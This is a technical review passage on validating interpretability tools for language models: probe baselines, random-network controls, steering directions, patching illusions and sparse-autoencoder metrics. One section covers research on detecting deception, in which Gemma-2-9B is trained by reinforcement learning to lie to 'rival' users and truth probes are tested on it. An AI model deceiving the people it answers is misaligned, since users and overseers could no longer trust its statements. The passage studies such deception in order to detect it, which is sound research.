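A better control preserves the shortcut that the probe might be using. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will succeed. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control shuffles the labels among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but breaks the link between a label and its state. The real probes beat this control by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, which is good evidence that they detect more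 than position.

### Randomly initialized networks

In Hewitt and Liang's results, a probe on an untrained network reached 96.3 percent accuracy, within one percentage point of the probes on ELMo. The activations of a network with random weights still contain information about its input. For example, the words "bomb" and "birthday" produce different activations, so a probe could learn to separate many harmful requests from harmless ones.

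Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, gathered findings of this kind. Their title refers to a study in which a standard brain-imaging analysis found apparent responses to photographs in a dead fish. They cite papers in which probes, SAEs and circuit discovery all gave plausible results on random networks. As a remedy, they propose repeating the whole analysis on B random networks and computing

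p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1).

With 20 random networks the smallest possible p-value is 0.048, and with 100 it is 0.0099.

They applied this test to three probing tasks, with 100 random networks for each. For the sentiment of film reviews, probes on every layer of BERT (a language model from 2018) beat guessing by a wide margin, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. For parts of speech, only probes on BERT's middle layers did significantly better than those on the random networks. The third task was to predict the coordinates of places from Pythia-160M's representations of their names. For this task, they randomized the layers but kept the trained word embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer. The embeddings alone explained about 45 percent of the variance in the coordinates, and passing them through random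 layers reduced this to about 38 percent. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and the difference was clearly significant by the last layers.

A probe that fails this test may still be detecting real information. Méloux and colleagues point out that much of the information about parts of speech is already in the word embeddings and survives random layers. The test measures what training added, and what counts as added depends on which weights the researcher randomizes. If a probe does equally well on a random network, that doesn't refute the claim that a developer can detect harmful requests from the activations, but it undermines the claim that the model learned to represent harm.

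The gap between trained and random networks can be wider in larger models. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for meaningful features in single activation dimensions of three models with 4 to 7 billion parameters. The trained models scored between 0.76 and 0.84, compared with 0.60 to 0.68 for versions with random weights. The paper used only one random network per model, so the p-value can't be lower than 0.5 by Méloux and colleagues' formula. Testing a few dozen more random networks per model would show whether the gap is larger than the variation between them.

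### The model's own output

Higher probe accuracy on a trained network than on a random one shows that training added information, but the model's output may contain that information too. Orgad and colleagues argued that models can encode the right answer and still give a wrong one. Their probes predicted errors better than scores based on output probabilities did. For Mistral-7B-Instruct on trivia, the probe had an AUROC of 0.85, and the best of those scores had an AUROC of 0.75.

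Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, studied how much of such a gap requires access to the activations. They asked Qwen3-0.6B whether a conclusion follows from a list of premises, YES or NO. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the others differed from a valid one by a single edit, such as an added "not". The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50 percent. A linear probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, even on forms of argument absent from its training data.

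The logit of YES minus the logit of NO, which requires no probe, had an AUROC of 0.887, so this result doesn't necessarily mean that the model encodes the right answer without outputting it. The model outputs YES whenever this margin is above zero, and as with the refusal scores, a good ranking doesn't help if the cutoff is in the wrong place. For example, if two valid conclusions have margins of 5 and 4 and two invalid ones have 3 and 2, the ranking is perfect, but the model outputs YES for all four. Moving the cutoff from 0 to 3.5 would make every answer right.

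In Qwen3-0.6B, the average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Villuri and colleagues fitted a single new cutoff on 29 of the 30 forms of argument, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each form. Accuracy rose to 81.0 percent. Placing the cutoff at the median margin worked equally well and requires knowing only that half the conclusions are valid. Adding four worked examples to the prompt moved the average margin almost to zero and raised accuracy to 81.9 percent, with no change to the cutoff.

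| Qwen3 model | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| AUROC of the YES–NO margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's advantage | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| Accuracy of the margin with a fitted cutoff | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

The 8B model's written answers were worse than the 4B model's because 113 of its 1,200 responses contained neither YES nor NO.

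The claim that models know more than they say can mean either that a model's written answer loses information that is in its logits, or that its logits lack information that is in its activations. Only the second gap requires a probe to find, and in these results it was between 0.008 and 0.076 AUROC. Comparing a probe's AUROC of 0.964 with an answer accuracy of 50 percent combines the two gaps and makes the probe seem to have found much more than it did.

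The second gap isn't negligible, though. At 0.6B, the margin misranked 11.3 percent of valid–invalid pairs, while the probe misranked only 3.6 percent. The probe's accuracy was 89.8 percent, almost 9 points above the margin's accuracy with a fitted cutoff. Some of this advantage may come from training, since the probe learned from labeled examples and the margin had at most one fitted number. The probe also relied on more than logic. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises from the prompt, a probe still reached 0.817, because an edited conclusion often sounds less plausible by itself.

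The evidence covers models of up to 8 billion parameters and short synthetic problems with YES or NO answers, and the result varies even within those limits. In a second task, the model had to check where an ant ends up after a few moves on a grid. On short paths, the 0.6B model's margin had an AUROC of 0.587, compared with 0.704 for the probe. When the prompt replaced YES and NO with arbitrary letters, the 4B model's margin fell to an AUROC of 0.03 in one configuration. It ranked nearly every pair backwards, which no choice of cutoff can correct.

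A misplaced cutoff doesn't explain all the earlier evidence either. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 factual questions. They measured knowledge as the share of right–wrong answer pairs in which the right answer scores higher. This measure depends only on ranking, so moving a cutoff doesn't affect it. They compared a probe with three scores based on the output. The best of these was the probability that the model outputs "True" when prompted to judge whether an answer is correct. The probe outperformed this score in all three models, by 14 percent in Llama-3-8B, 57 percent in Gemma-2-9B and 40 percent on average.

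One of their questions was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine. Gemma gave both "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" a 0.98 probability of being correct, while the probe ranked both correct answers above all four wrong ones. As in Villuri and colleagues' study, the probe was trained on labels and the output scores weren't. A fairer baseline would be a classifier trained on several output scores with the same labels.

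The result also depends on how much of the output the baseline includes. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked vision-language models whether a picture contained a certain object. The logits of "Yes" and "No" mostly carried information that affects the answer, such as how noisy the image was. Probes given more of the top logits could also recover the object's size and material, which the question hadn't mentioned. Information missing from a two-token margin may therefore still be in the rest of the next-token distribution.

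### Labels that coincide with something else

A probe can pass all of these comparisons and still detect the wrong property, if that property coincides with the label in the training data. Whether a model answers correctly, for example, depends partly on how hard the question is. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) predicted each model's correctness from its own activations and from another model's activations on the same question. On the full test sets, the other model's activations usually worked about as well. The models were both right or both wrong on about 80 percent of factual questions, so a probe could do well by detecting questions that are easy for most models. On questions where only one of the two models was right, a model's own activations worked about 5 percent better for facts and no better for mathematics.

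Truth probes have a similar problem when researchers train them only on honest answers. Jayabahu (2026) studied this with a game in *The Truth Was Never Gone*. The system prompt states a secret bit, and a user who is either an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It replies with one of two letters, whose meanings change on every trial so that a probe can't simply learn which letter comes next.

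| When the secret bit is 1 | Ally asks | Rival asks |
|---|---|---|
| True bit | 1 | 1 |
| Answer the game prescribes | 1 | 0 |

On ally trials, the label for the truth and the label for the prescribed answer are identical, so a probe trained only on these trials could be detecting either one. Testing it on more ally trials can't show which. On rival trials the labels are opposites, so the probe's AUROCs for the two must add up to 1.

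Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B until it lied on every rival trial tested. At the last layer, the probe trained on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth on rival trials. An AUROC this far below 0.5 means the probe ranked almost every pair backwards, as a probe for the prescribed answer would. It doesn't show that the model had learned to hide or discard the truth. A probe trained on both ally and rival trials, with the true bit as the label, scored 1.000 on the same activations. Probes trained on ally trials don't always reverse the ranking on rival trials. In a version of Mistral-7B that gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, the ally-trained probe scored 0.969.

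The mixed training set had about 700 examples and the ally set about 350. Jayabahu didn't compare sets of equal size, so we can't attribute the whole gain to separating the two labels. The prompt also states the bit, so the mixed probe may be detecting a copy of the input. To test this, Jayabahu had Gemma infer the bit by comparing two quantities. A mixed probe's accuracy stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, which is evidence against simple copying, although this model lied on only some rival trials. Perfect accuracy doesn't show that the model uses the bit, and testing that requires an intervention.

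Mixed training didn't produce a general truth detector. When Jayabahu applied probes trained on the stated bit to the inferred bit in the reward-trained Gemma, without retraining them, the AUROC fell as low as 0.282. Mixed training also needs labeled examples of deception, which a developer may not have for a model that nobody has caught lying. Labels are just as hard to get for other properties that don't show in the output, such as unspoken evaluation awareness.

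Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, found that separating two labels can be harder outside such a game. Answers that a model judges correct usually are correct, so Lu looked for cases where judgment and correctness conflict. Lu had four models with up to 14 billion parameters answer mathematics and film questions, then judge each answer in a separate prompt. Lu computed a probe direction on one subject, as the average activation for correct answers minus the average for incorrect ones, and tested it on the other. Although the probe's labels came only from correctness, its rankings followed the model's judgment. In all eight tests, it tended to rank wrong answers that the model had judged correct above right answers that the model had judged incorrect, with AUROCs from 0.567 to 0.874.

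Lu then used the conflict cases to compute a direction for correctness that gives equal weight to answers the model believed and answers it rejected. On the other subject, this direction still ranked the conflicting answers worse than chance in all eight tests. This may differ from Jayabahu's result because the secret bit was in the prompt, whereas a model that confidently believes a wrong answer may have no internal representation of the right one. Lu tested only differences between averages, so a trained classifier might do better. The sample also included only confident judgments on questions that a model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, so it doesn't show how often a correctness probe would follow the model's judgment in ordinary use.

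## Testing whether the model uses what a probe reads

Researchers usually test whether a model uses the property a probe detects by removing the probe's direction from the activations, or adding more of it, and checking whether the output changes. But the direction that detects a property best is often not the one that changes the output most, and either result, a change or no change, can have several explanations.

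### Removing what a probe reads

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses grammatical information when it predicts words, examining one property at a time.

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property, such as a word's part of speech, from BERT's activations.
2. Remove the directions that the classifier uses.
3. Train a new classifier on what is left, and repeat until its accuracy is within one point of always guessing the most common label.
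4. Have BERT predict words from the altered activations.

Repeating the removal matters because a model can encode the same information along several directions. But removing many directions harms a model regardless of what they encode, so Elazar and colleagues also removed equal numbers of random directions. Before any removal, BERT predicted 94 percent of words correctly. The figure is so high because BERT could see each word in its input.

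| Property | Probe accuracy | Guessing the most common label | Word prediction, property removed | Word prediction, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label (grammatical role) | 76.0% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5% | 13.2% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
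| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The probes detected phrase boundaries far better than chance, yet removing this information didn't lower BERT's accuracy. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries only in earlier layers. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the accuracy BERT lost when each was removed is about −0.09. Probe accuracy therefore did not predict which properties mattered, although six is a small sample.

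The result for dependency labels is hard to interpret. The procedure removed up to 738 of 768 dimensions, and removing random ones lowered accuracy nearly as much. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word that BERT had to predict, as in its training, accuracy was 4.67 percent after either kind of removal. They also gave the true labels back to the model and retrained its last step. Accuracy recovered to 97 percent for the 12 parts of speech but only to 74 percent for dependency labels, which shows that removing dependency information had also removed other information.

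### Why the best detector may be a poor lever

Researchers often reuse a probe's direction for steering. For basic statistical reasons, the best direction for detecting a property can differ from the best one for changing it.

Let Δμ be the average activation for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones. Let Σ be the within-class covariance, which describes how the dimensions vary together among requests with the same label. Along a direction w, the two averages are w·Δμ apart, and requests within a class have a variance of wᵀΣw. A good detector puts the averages far apart relative to that spread, so it maximizes

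(w·Δμ)² / (wᵀΣw).

At the maximum, Σw is proportional to Δμ, which gives

w ∝ Σ⁻¹Δμ.

This is the Fisher discriminant. If the activations in both classes follow Gaussian distributions with the same covariance, no other score has a higher AUROC.

A case with two dimensions shows what the inverse covariance does. Suppose the mean difference is (1, 0), each dimension has a variance of 1 within each class, and the correlation between them is 0.8. Then

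Σ = [1, 0.8; 0.8, 1] and Σ⁻¹ = (1/0.36) · [1, −0.8; −0.8, 1],

so the best detector points along (1, −0.8). It gives a large weight to dimension 2, on which the two classes have the same average.

The weight helps because the dimensions share noise. For example, dimension 1 might rise with both the harmfulness and the length of a request, and dimension 2 with length alone. Subtracting 0.8 times dimension 2 cancels much of the effect of length. The class averages stay 1 apart, but the standard deviation within each class falls from 1 to 0.6. If both classes are Gaussian, AUROC rises from 0.76 to 0.88.

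This direction can be worse for steering. Adding (1, 0) to the average harmless activation produces the average harmful one, but adding (1, −0.8) produces a harmful value on dimension 1 with the dimension 2 value of a much shorter request, a combination that would be rare in either class. If later layers decide whether to refuse from dimension 1 alone, a push along (1, −0.8) has only 78 percent of the effect of an equally large push along (1, 0). The rest of the push changes the model's representation of length.

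The mean difference isn't guaranteed to be the most effective direction to add either. If the later layers respond to a weighted sum r·h, adding a vector v changes their response by r·v, which for vectors of equal norm is largest when v points along r. If the later layers corrected for length themselves, for example, r could be (1, −0.8), and adding the probe's direction would then have the largest effect. Neither Σ nor Δμ determines r, so finding the most effective direction takes an experiment.

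### Comparing directions at the same side effect

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a whole family of directions between the two extremes:

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ,

where I is the identity matrix. In the example above, this is (1, −0.8/(1 + λ)). It equals the discriminant at λ = 0, is (1, −0.4) at λ = 1, and approaches the mean difference as λ grows. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, usually more than the number of labeled examples, so the estimated Σ has no inverse and some positive λ is necessary. Sadeghi and Becker express λ in multiples of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension.

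The study tested three instruction-tuned models with 8 to 12 billion parameters on two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment. For truthfulness, the steering effect was the change in the log-likelihood of the true answer minus that of the most likely false one. For sentiment, it was the change in the log-odds of positive over negative words after "Overall, the experience was".

A direction could show a larger effect in such a comparison just by disturbing the model more. To prevent this, they measured the average KL divergence that each intervention caused on 200 neutral sentences. For each model and concept, they compared all directions at the same small divergence, which ranged from 0.0013 to 0.0028 nats. The table gives each steering effect as a multiple of the mean difference's effect.

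| Concept | Model | λ = τ | λ = 10τ | λ = 100τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 0.21 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.25 | 0.80 | 1.12 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.64 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment | Llama | 0.76 | 1.21 | 1.29 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.79 | 1.42 | 1.51 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 1.00 | 1.27 | 1.16 |

Detection was best near λ = τ, where AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.98, and worse at the mean difference, where they ranged from 0.60 to 0.89. So for truthfulness in Llama, a direction that detected the concept almost perfectly had about a fifth of the steering effect of one that detected it less well.

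Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model. In 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering directions matched the best probing directions or lay further toward the mean difference. The 60 results aren't independent, since neighboring layers have similar activations, and the criterion allows ties. But the ordering also held in all six combinations of model and concept when the probe and the steering experiment used matching texts, which is good evidence that it isn't an artifact of the prompts.

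The direction with the largest effect was less stable. For sentiment, an intermediate direction chosen on one set of reviews had a 27 to 56 percent larger effect on another set than the mean difference did. With matching texts, this advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank to 31 percent in Qwen.

These steering effects are themselves proxies. In Llama, steering with the mean difference moved the truthfulness margin by 0.33 nats. This multiplies the odds between the two answers by about 1.4, which changes the model's choice only when the answers are nearly tied.

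Sadeghi and Becker also tested written answers by steering the models toward saying they didn't know. They counted how often this replaced wrong answers that the models had given inconsistently across samples.

| Increase in abstentions, percentage points | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 44 | 30 | 18 |
| Best probe direction | 32 | 28 | 18 |
| Random direction | 7 | 9 | 1 |

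In this test, intervening along the probe's direction worked nearly as well as intervening along the mean difference in two of the three models. The test changed the concept as well as the measure, so the smaller gap may have nothing to do with using written answers. Even so, the evidence that intervening along probe directions works poorly is stronger for score margins than for what the models write.

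### Separating what the probe reads from what the model uses

Even if a probe's direction affects the output, part of that direction may be irrelevant. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, split a published truth probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into SAE features. They asked the model to judge factual statements as true or false and instructed it to answer incorrectly.

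Tiwari and colleagues ranked the SAE's 16,384 features by how closely each feature's direction aligned with the probe's, and separately by how sensitive the logit difference between "True" and "False" was to the feature's activation. The top 100 features in each ranking had 12 in common, compared with 0.6 expected by chance. When they ablated groups of features, removing shared features changed up to 27 percent of the answers, while removing probe-only features changed 6 percent and removing random ones changed 1 percent.

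The typical gap was smaller. The 27 percent came from removing 54 features, and removing 16 shared features changed 13 percent of answers. Over five runs with 23 features, removing shared features changed an average of 10.5 percent of answers, and removing probe-only features changed 5.9 percent. On statements that Tiwari and colleagues had not used for the rankings, the figures were 12.2 and 8.5 percent.

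Some difference was also expected, because the shared features had to rank high for their influence on the margin that decides the answer. The more informative result is that removing probe-only features changed fewer answers than removing shared ones, even though it shifted the probe's score about five times as much.

Alignment also doesn't reflect whether a feature is active. Removing an inactive feature does nothing, however much weight the probe gives it. Tiwari and colleagues also selected 16 features that accounted for most of the probe's score once their activations were included. Removing these changed 17.6 percent of answers, compared with 13 percent for 16 shared features, even though the selection used no information about the model's output. In this case, the probe's weights were a fairly good guide to what the model used when combined with the activations, but a poor one alone.

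Removing features can also change a model's answers without making them more honest. In a test on 800 statements, removing shared features switched 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". Accuracy didn't rise from its initial 40 percent. The features affected the model's answers, but removing them mainly made it say "False" more often.

### Detecting an error without correcting it

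Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, tried to use a signal that a probe can read to fix a model's mistakes. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 10,178 medical exam questions ten times each. Liu labeled a wrong answer "overthinking" if it followed long reasoning and at least 60 percent of the model's answers to that question were right. These errors look like good targets for steering because the model usually answers the question correctly.

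A probe distinguished overthinking from correct responses with up to 81.5 percent accuracy. Accuracy in distinguishing overthinking from other errors was lower, at 71.6 percent, which is only 4.9 points above always guessing the more common class.

Liu then tried 29 steering configurations, varying the method, layer and strength, mostly on a test set of 1,273 questions, but none reliably improved accuracy.

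| Intervention | Change in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Steering with a direction for each type of error | −0.2 |
| The same at three layers | +0.2 |
| The same at five layers | −1.6 |
| Steering with the direction common to all errors | −12.1 |
| Removing the overthinking direction | −3.6 |
| Removing a random direction (average of ten) | +0.3 |

The probe's confidence on a question also had almost no correlation (−0.002) with the effect of steering on that question, so it didn't predict which questions steering would help. However, when steering helps about as many questions as it harms, noise in the individual outcomes can hide a weak relationship.

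Steering changed 38 to 56 percent of the answers in the conditions that Liu reran to save the full text, and the same code successfully steered refusal, so the failures weren't due to steering having no effect at all. But a modest benefit remains possible, because the 95 percent interval around the −0.2 result runs from −2.8 to +2.4 points. Liu argues that 29 results near zero would be extremely unlikely if the true effect were 2.5 points, but the calculation treats the tests as independent even though they share a model and questions.

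Timing may explain part of the result. The probe read the last token of a finished response. A probe at the end of the prompt was right only 54.4 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing. The signal therefore arose mostly while the model was writing, and some of it may be an effect of the mistake rather than its cause. It can still help a developer decide which answers to withhold. On the test set, a related probe predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.610, compared with 0.569 for the best of five uncertainty scores.

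### Removing truth directions from a persona

For the forum post *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, Ghosh (2026) told models from four families to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. The models then labeled as true 41 to 89 percent of the falsehoods people believed in 1500, up from 3 to 6 percent without the persona. The truth probes' readings also shifted toward "true".

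The persona's apparent effect on what the model represents as true seems to explain little of the change in its answers. When Ghosh removed the truth directions, the persona's effect on the answers shrank by only 0 to 13 percent. For example, if the persona had raised agreement from 5 to 65 percent, a 13 percent reduction would leave agreement at about 57 percent. A separate probe at the position where the model answers correlated with the answer at 0.82 to 0.94 but accounted for only 1 to 18 percent of the effect.

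Ghosh reports similar results when the models wrote full sentences, so the finding doesn't depend on one-word answers. Ghosh is fairly confident about the effect but less certain of the mechanism. The post covers only linear probes, so the model might still use information about truth in a form that these probes don't detect. But the experiment does count against using the probes' shift as evidence that the answer depends on the directions they read.

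### When an intervention has no effect

A null result may only mean that the researcher steered in the wrong direction. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, trained probes on Pythia models of six sizes at eight training checkpoints. The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.99 from the earliest checkpoint, after 1,000 steps. But in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, steering along the probe's direction had no more effect than steering along random directions with vectors of the same size. In the other five, steering made the right answer less likely in four and more likely in one. About two of the 48 would fall outside the normal range by chance.

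Xun reports that stronger steering didn't help in the null cases, so insufficient strength isn't the obvious explanation. But Xun steered only along the probes' own directions, which Sadeghi and Becker found to have weak effects. The null results show that these directions had little influence, not that the models ignored the information. Steering along the mean difference would have been a useful comparison.

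Trying several directions makes a null result more convincing. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes seven ways of choosing a direction, including the probe's weights, the mean difference and three trained adapters. None consistently improved answers to new questions. One adapter raised the reward it was trained on, but did no better than a random direction on 12 held-out tasks. With so few tasks, the experiment could have missed a modest improvement.

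The angle between a detecting direction and a steering direction isn't a reliable shortcut for testing whether the model uses what a probe reads. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), the two directions were nearly perpendicular for both text format and hallucination. The paper recommends testing whether the steering direction also detects. For hallucination, the steering direction detected only moderately well, with an AUROC of about 0.7, while a dedicated detector reached 1.000.

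A weak intervention may not change any answers, and a strong one may damage the model enough to cancel a benefit. In one of Liu's tests, intervening along a direction that separates correct from overthinking responses changed accuracy by +1.5 points, which wasn't distinguishable from zero, and by −3.8 points at a higher strength. Researchers should therefore report results at several strengths, alongside results for random directions that have the same side effect.

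Backup pathways, such as a second head that can trigger the same refusal, are harder to rule out. Elazar and colleagues' repeated removal eliminates linear copies of the information from one set of activations, but not nonlinear copies or information that reaches the output by another route. Liu also cites McKenzie and colleagues (2026), who found circuits that counteract interventions. A researcher can look for a backup by removing several candidate routes together, or by intervening at a later point where they join.

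A probe's failure to read a concept is also poor evidence that researchers can't steer it. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studied function vectors, which make a model perform a task when added to its activations. Across 12 tasks and six models, steering sometimes produced the right answer even though the logit lens couldn't find it at any layer. A more flexible probe recovered the answer in five of ten such cases, but none of the decoders tested recovered it in the other five.

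These results seem to conflict with Billa's finding that logit-lens accuracy predicted steering well in several models. Billa attributes this to the output step being nearly linear, so that adding a vector has roughly the effect the output step would produce from that vector alone. This explanation covers the vector's direct effect on the logits. Function vectors may instead change what later layers compute, in which case the answer doesn't have to be readable where the researcher adds the vector.

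### When an intervention works

A successful intervention shows that changing the activations can change behavior, but not that the model normally produces the behavior that way. For example, Hase and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that the layers where patching locates a fact don't predict which layers are best to edit to change it. An edit can therefore succeed in a layer that the patching results give little reason to choose.

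In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) identified a related problem with patching a single direction. A model with three internal units is enough to show the problem. Let x be 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one, and suppose the model refuses when its output is 1.

| Unit | Value in ordinary runs | Weight in the output |
|---|---|---|
| A | x | 0 |
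| B | 0 | 2 |
| C | x | 1 |

The output is 2B + C, which equals x because B is always 0. The model therefore detects harmful requests through C alone. Unit A stores the same information, but the output doesn't depend on it.

Suppose a researcher patches the direction that combines A and B equally, using a harmful request as the source and a harmless one as the target. The patch moves the units in the harmless run from (0, 0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5, 0), so the output becomes 2 × 0.5 + 0 = 1 and the model refuses. The patch has used information from A, which normally has no effect, to change B, which normally never varies.

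Ablating the direction doesn't expose the mistake. In a harmful run, the units start at (1, 0, 1). Removing the component along the direction leaves (0.5, −0.5, 1), and the output falls to 2 × (−0.5) + 1 = 0, so the direction appears both sufficient and necessary for refusal. Patching the units separately exposes the mistake, because patching A or B alone changes nothing, while patching C alone makes the model refuse.

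Makelov and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion and reported examples from both the IOI task and factual recall. They also proposed that it explains the mismatch between locating facts and editing them. In a reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argued that the definition is too broad, because some intuitive and desirable explanations would also count as illusions. They attributed the reported examples to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions.

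The dispute doesn't change the arithmetic of the three-unit example, but it affects how often researchers should expect such cases in practice. Makelov and colleagues didn't reject patching single directions, and they gave a successful example from the IOI task, where earlier circuit analysis had indicated where to look.

Steering raises a similar concern. Liu cites a proof by Mishra and colleagues (2026) that steering moves activations outside the set that prompts can produce. Components that are inactive in ordinary use could then affect the output, as unit B does in the example.

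Whether this matters depends on the claim. A developer who wants to make the model refuse can use the patch on A and B if it works reliably and its side effects are acceptable. For a claim about how the model normally refuses, the researcher also needs to show that the patched units vary in ordinary runs and that the output depends on that variation.

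## Scoring sparse autoencoders by reconstruction and benchmarks

Researchers can score a probe against labels because they chose the property it detects in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its features without labels, and nobody has a list of a language model's true features to compare them with. So researchers usually score an SAE by how well it reconstructs the model's activations, or by benchmarks that use its features for some task. Both scores are proxies when the claim is about behavior, such as "this feature makes the model refuse".

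### Reconstruction error, sparsity and loss recovered

An SAE's encoder turns an activation vector x into a list of feature activations h, and its decoder turns h back into an approximation x̂. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, write the basic version as

h = ReLU(W_E·x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D·h + b_D.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is off unless its input is positive. Training adjusts the weights W and the constants b to minimize

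‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |h_i|.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes feature activity, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. Papers usually report three scores.

| Score | Formula | Better when |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | Average of ‖x − x̂‖² | Lower |
| Sparsity (L0) | Average number of active features per token | Lower, at the same error |
| Loss recovered | (H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀) | Closer to 1 |

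H_orig is the model's average next-token loss, H* is its loss when x̂ replaces x, and H₀ is its loss when zeros replace x. The loss on one token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

Suppose the original loss is 2.0, the loss with reconstructions is 2.2, and the loss with zeros is 12. Loss recovered is (2.2 − 12) / (2.0 − 12), or 98 percent. If the extra 0.2 nats are spread evenly, the actual next token is still 82 percent as likely as before, which changes few answers. But if the whole increase falls on 5 percent of the tokens, the loss on each rises by 4 nats, which makes the actual next token about 55 times less likely. A probability of 0.9 would drop to 0.016. If the openings of refusals were among those tokens, the model could almost stop refusing while the SAE still scored 98 percent. SAEBench computes the score on 3,200 sequences of 128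 tokens from web pages, where a chatbot's refusals are presumably very rare. Counting refusals in responses written with the reconstructions in place would reveal the problem.

The score also depends heavily on H₀. Zeroing a layer can damage a model so badly that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. If a milder ablation gave a loss of 4 instead of 12, the same SAE would recover 90 percent. The raw increase of 0.2 nats doesn't depend on H₀, but it is an average, so it can still hide a few large increases.

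Good reconstruction with few active features doesn't guarantee that the features are meaningful. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an SAE with unlimited features could in theory reconstruct every activation with just one active feature. It would only need a separate feature for each activation, and such features would explain nothing.

Feature absorption is a more realistic problem. Suppose an SAE has one feature for harmful requests and another for phishing. Every phishing request is harmful, so both features should be active on it. But the SAE can use one fewer active feature if the phishing feature also writes the "harmful" direction and the general feature stays off for phishing. This lowers L0 without changing the reconstruction, so the SAE's scores improve. A researcher who ablates the "harmful request" feature will then find that the model still refuses phishing requests, and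 may wrongly conclude that harmfulness plays no part in those refusals.

### What SAEBench added

SAEBench scores each SAE on eight metrics. They differ in whether they involve the language model's output at all.

| Metric | What it measures | Uses the model's output? |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Next-token prediction with reconstructions in place | Yes |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing features lowers accuracy on hazardous biology questions but not on others | Yes |
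| RAVEL | Whether editing features changes one fact about a city or person but leaves related facts alone | Yes |
| Sparse probing | Accuracy of a classifier that reads only a few features | No |
| Feature absorption | How much of a concept has moved from its main features into others | No |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether ablating a few features removes a bias from a probe | No |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether ablating the features for one class harms only that class's probe | No |
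| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can predict when a feature is active from a written description of it | No |

For SCR, the researcher might train a probe for profession on biographies in which every doctor is a man and every nurse is a woman, so the probe can succeed by detecting gender. The researcher then ablates the N features most associated with gender and measures how much the probe improves on biographies where gender and profession are unrelated.

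Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs, mainly on Gemma-2-2B. Their clearest case of disagreement between metrics was the Matryoshka SAE, which learns nested dictionaries so that a small group of its features has to reconstruct the activations without the rest. With fewer than 100 active features, it ranked fifth of the seven designs on the trade-off between sparsity and loss recovered, but over the usual range of sparsity it was the best design on five of the eight metrics. Increasing dictionary size from about 4,000 features to 65,000 improved loss recovered and automated interpretability, but worsened absorption for all designs and SCR for most.

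They conclude that gains in sparsity and fidelity don't reliably carry over to practical performance. The evidence better supports the narrower conclusion that these gains don't predict other proxies. Of the five metrics on which Matryoshka led, only RAVEL involves the model's output. On unlearning, which is closer to a practical task, the basic ReLU design performed about as well as the others despite having the worst loss recovered. However, only one of the available unlearning tests was usable, because Gemma-2-2B lacked the knowledge the others required. Matryoshka's advantage on SCR also disappeared in the much smaller Pythia-160M, perhaps because that model represents concepts such as professions less well.

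### Comparing SAEs with simpler methods

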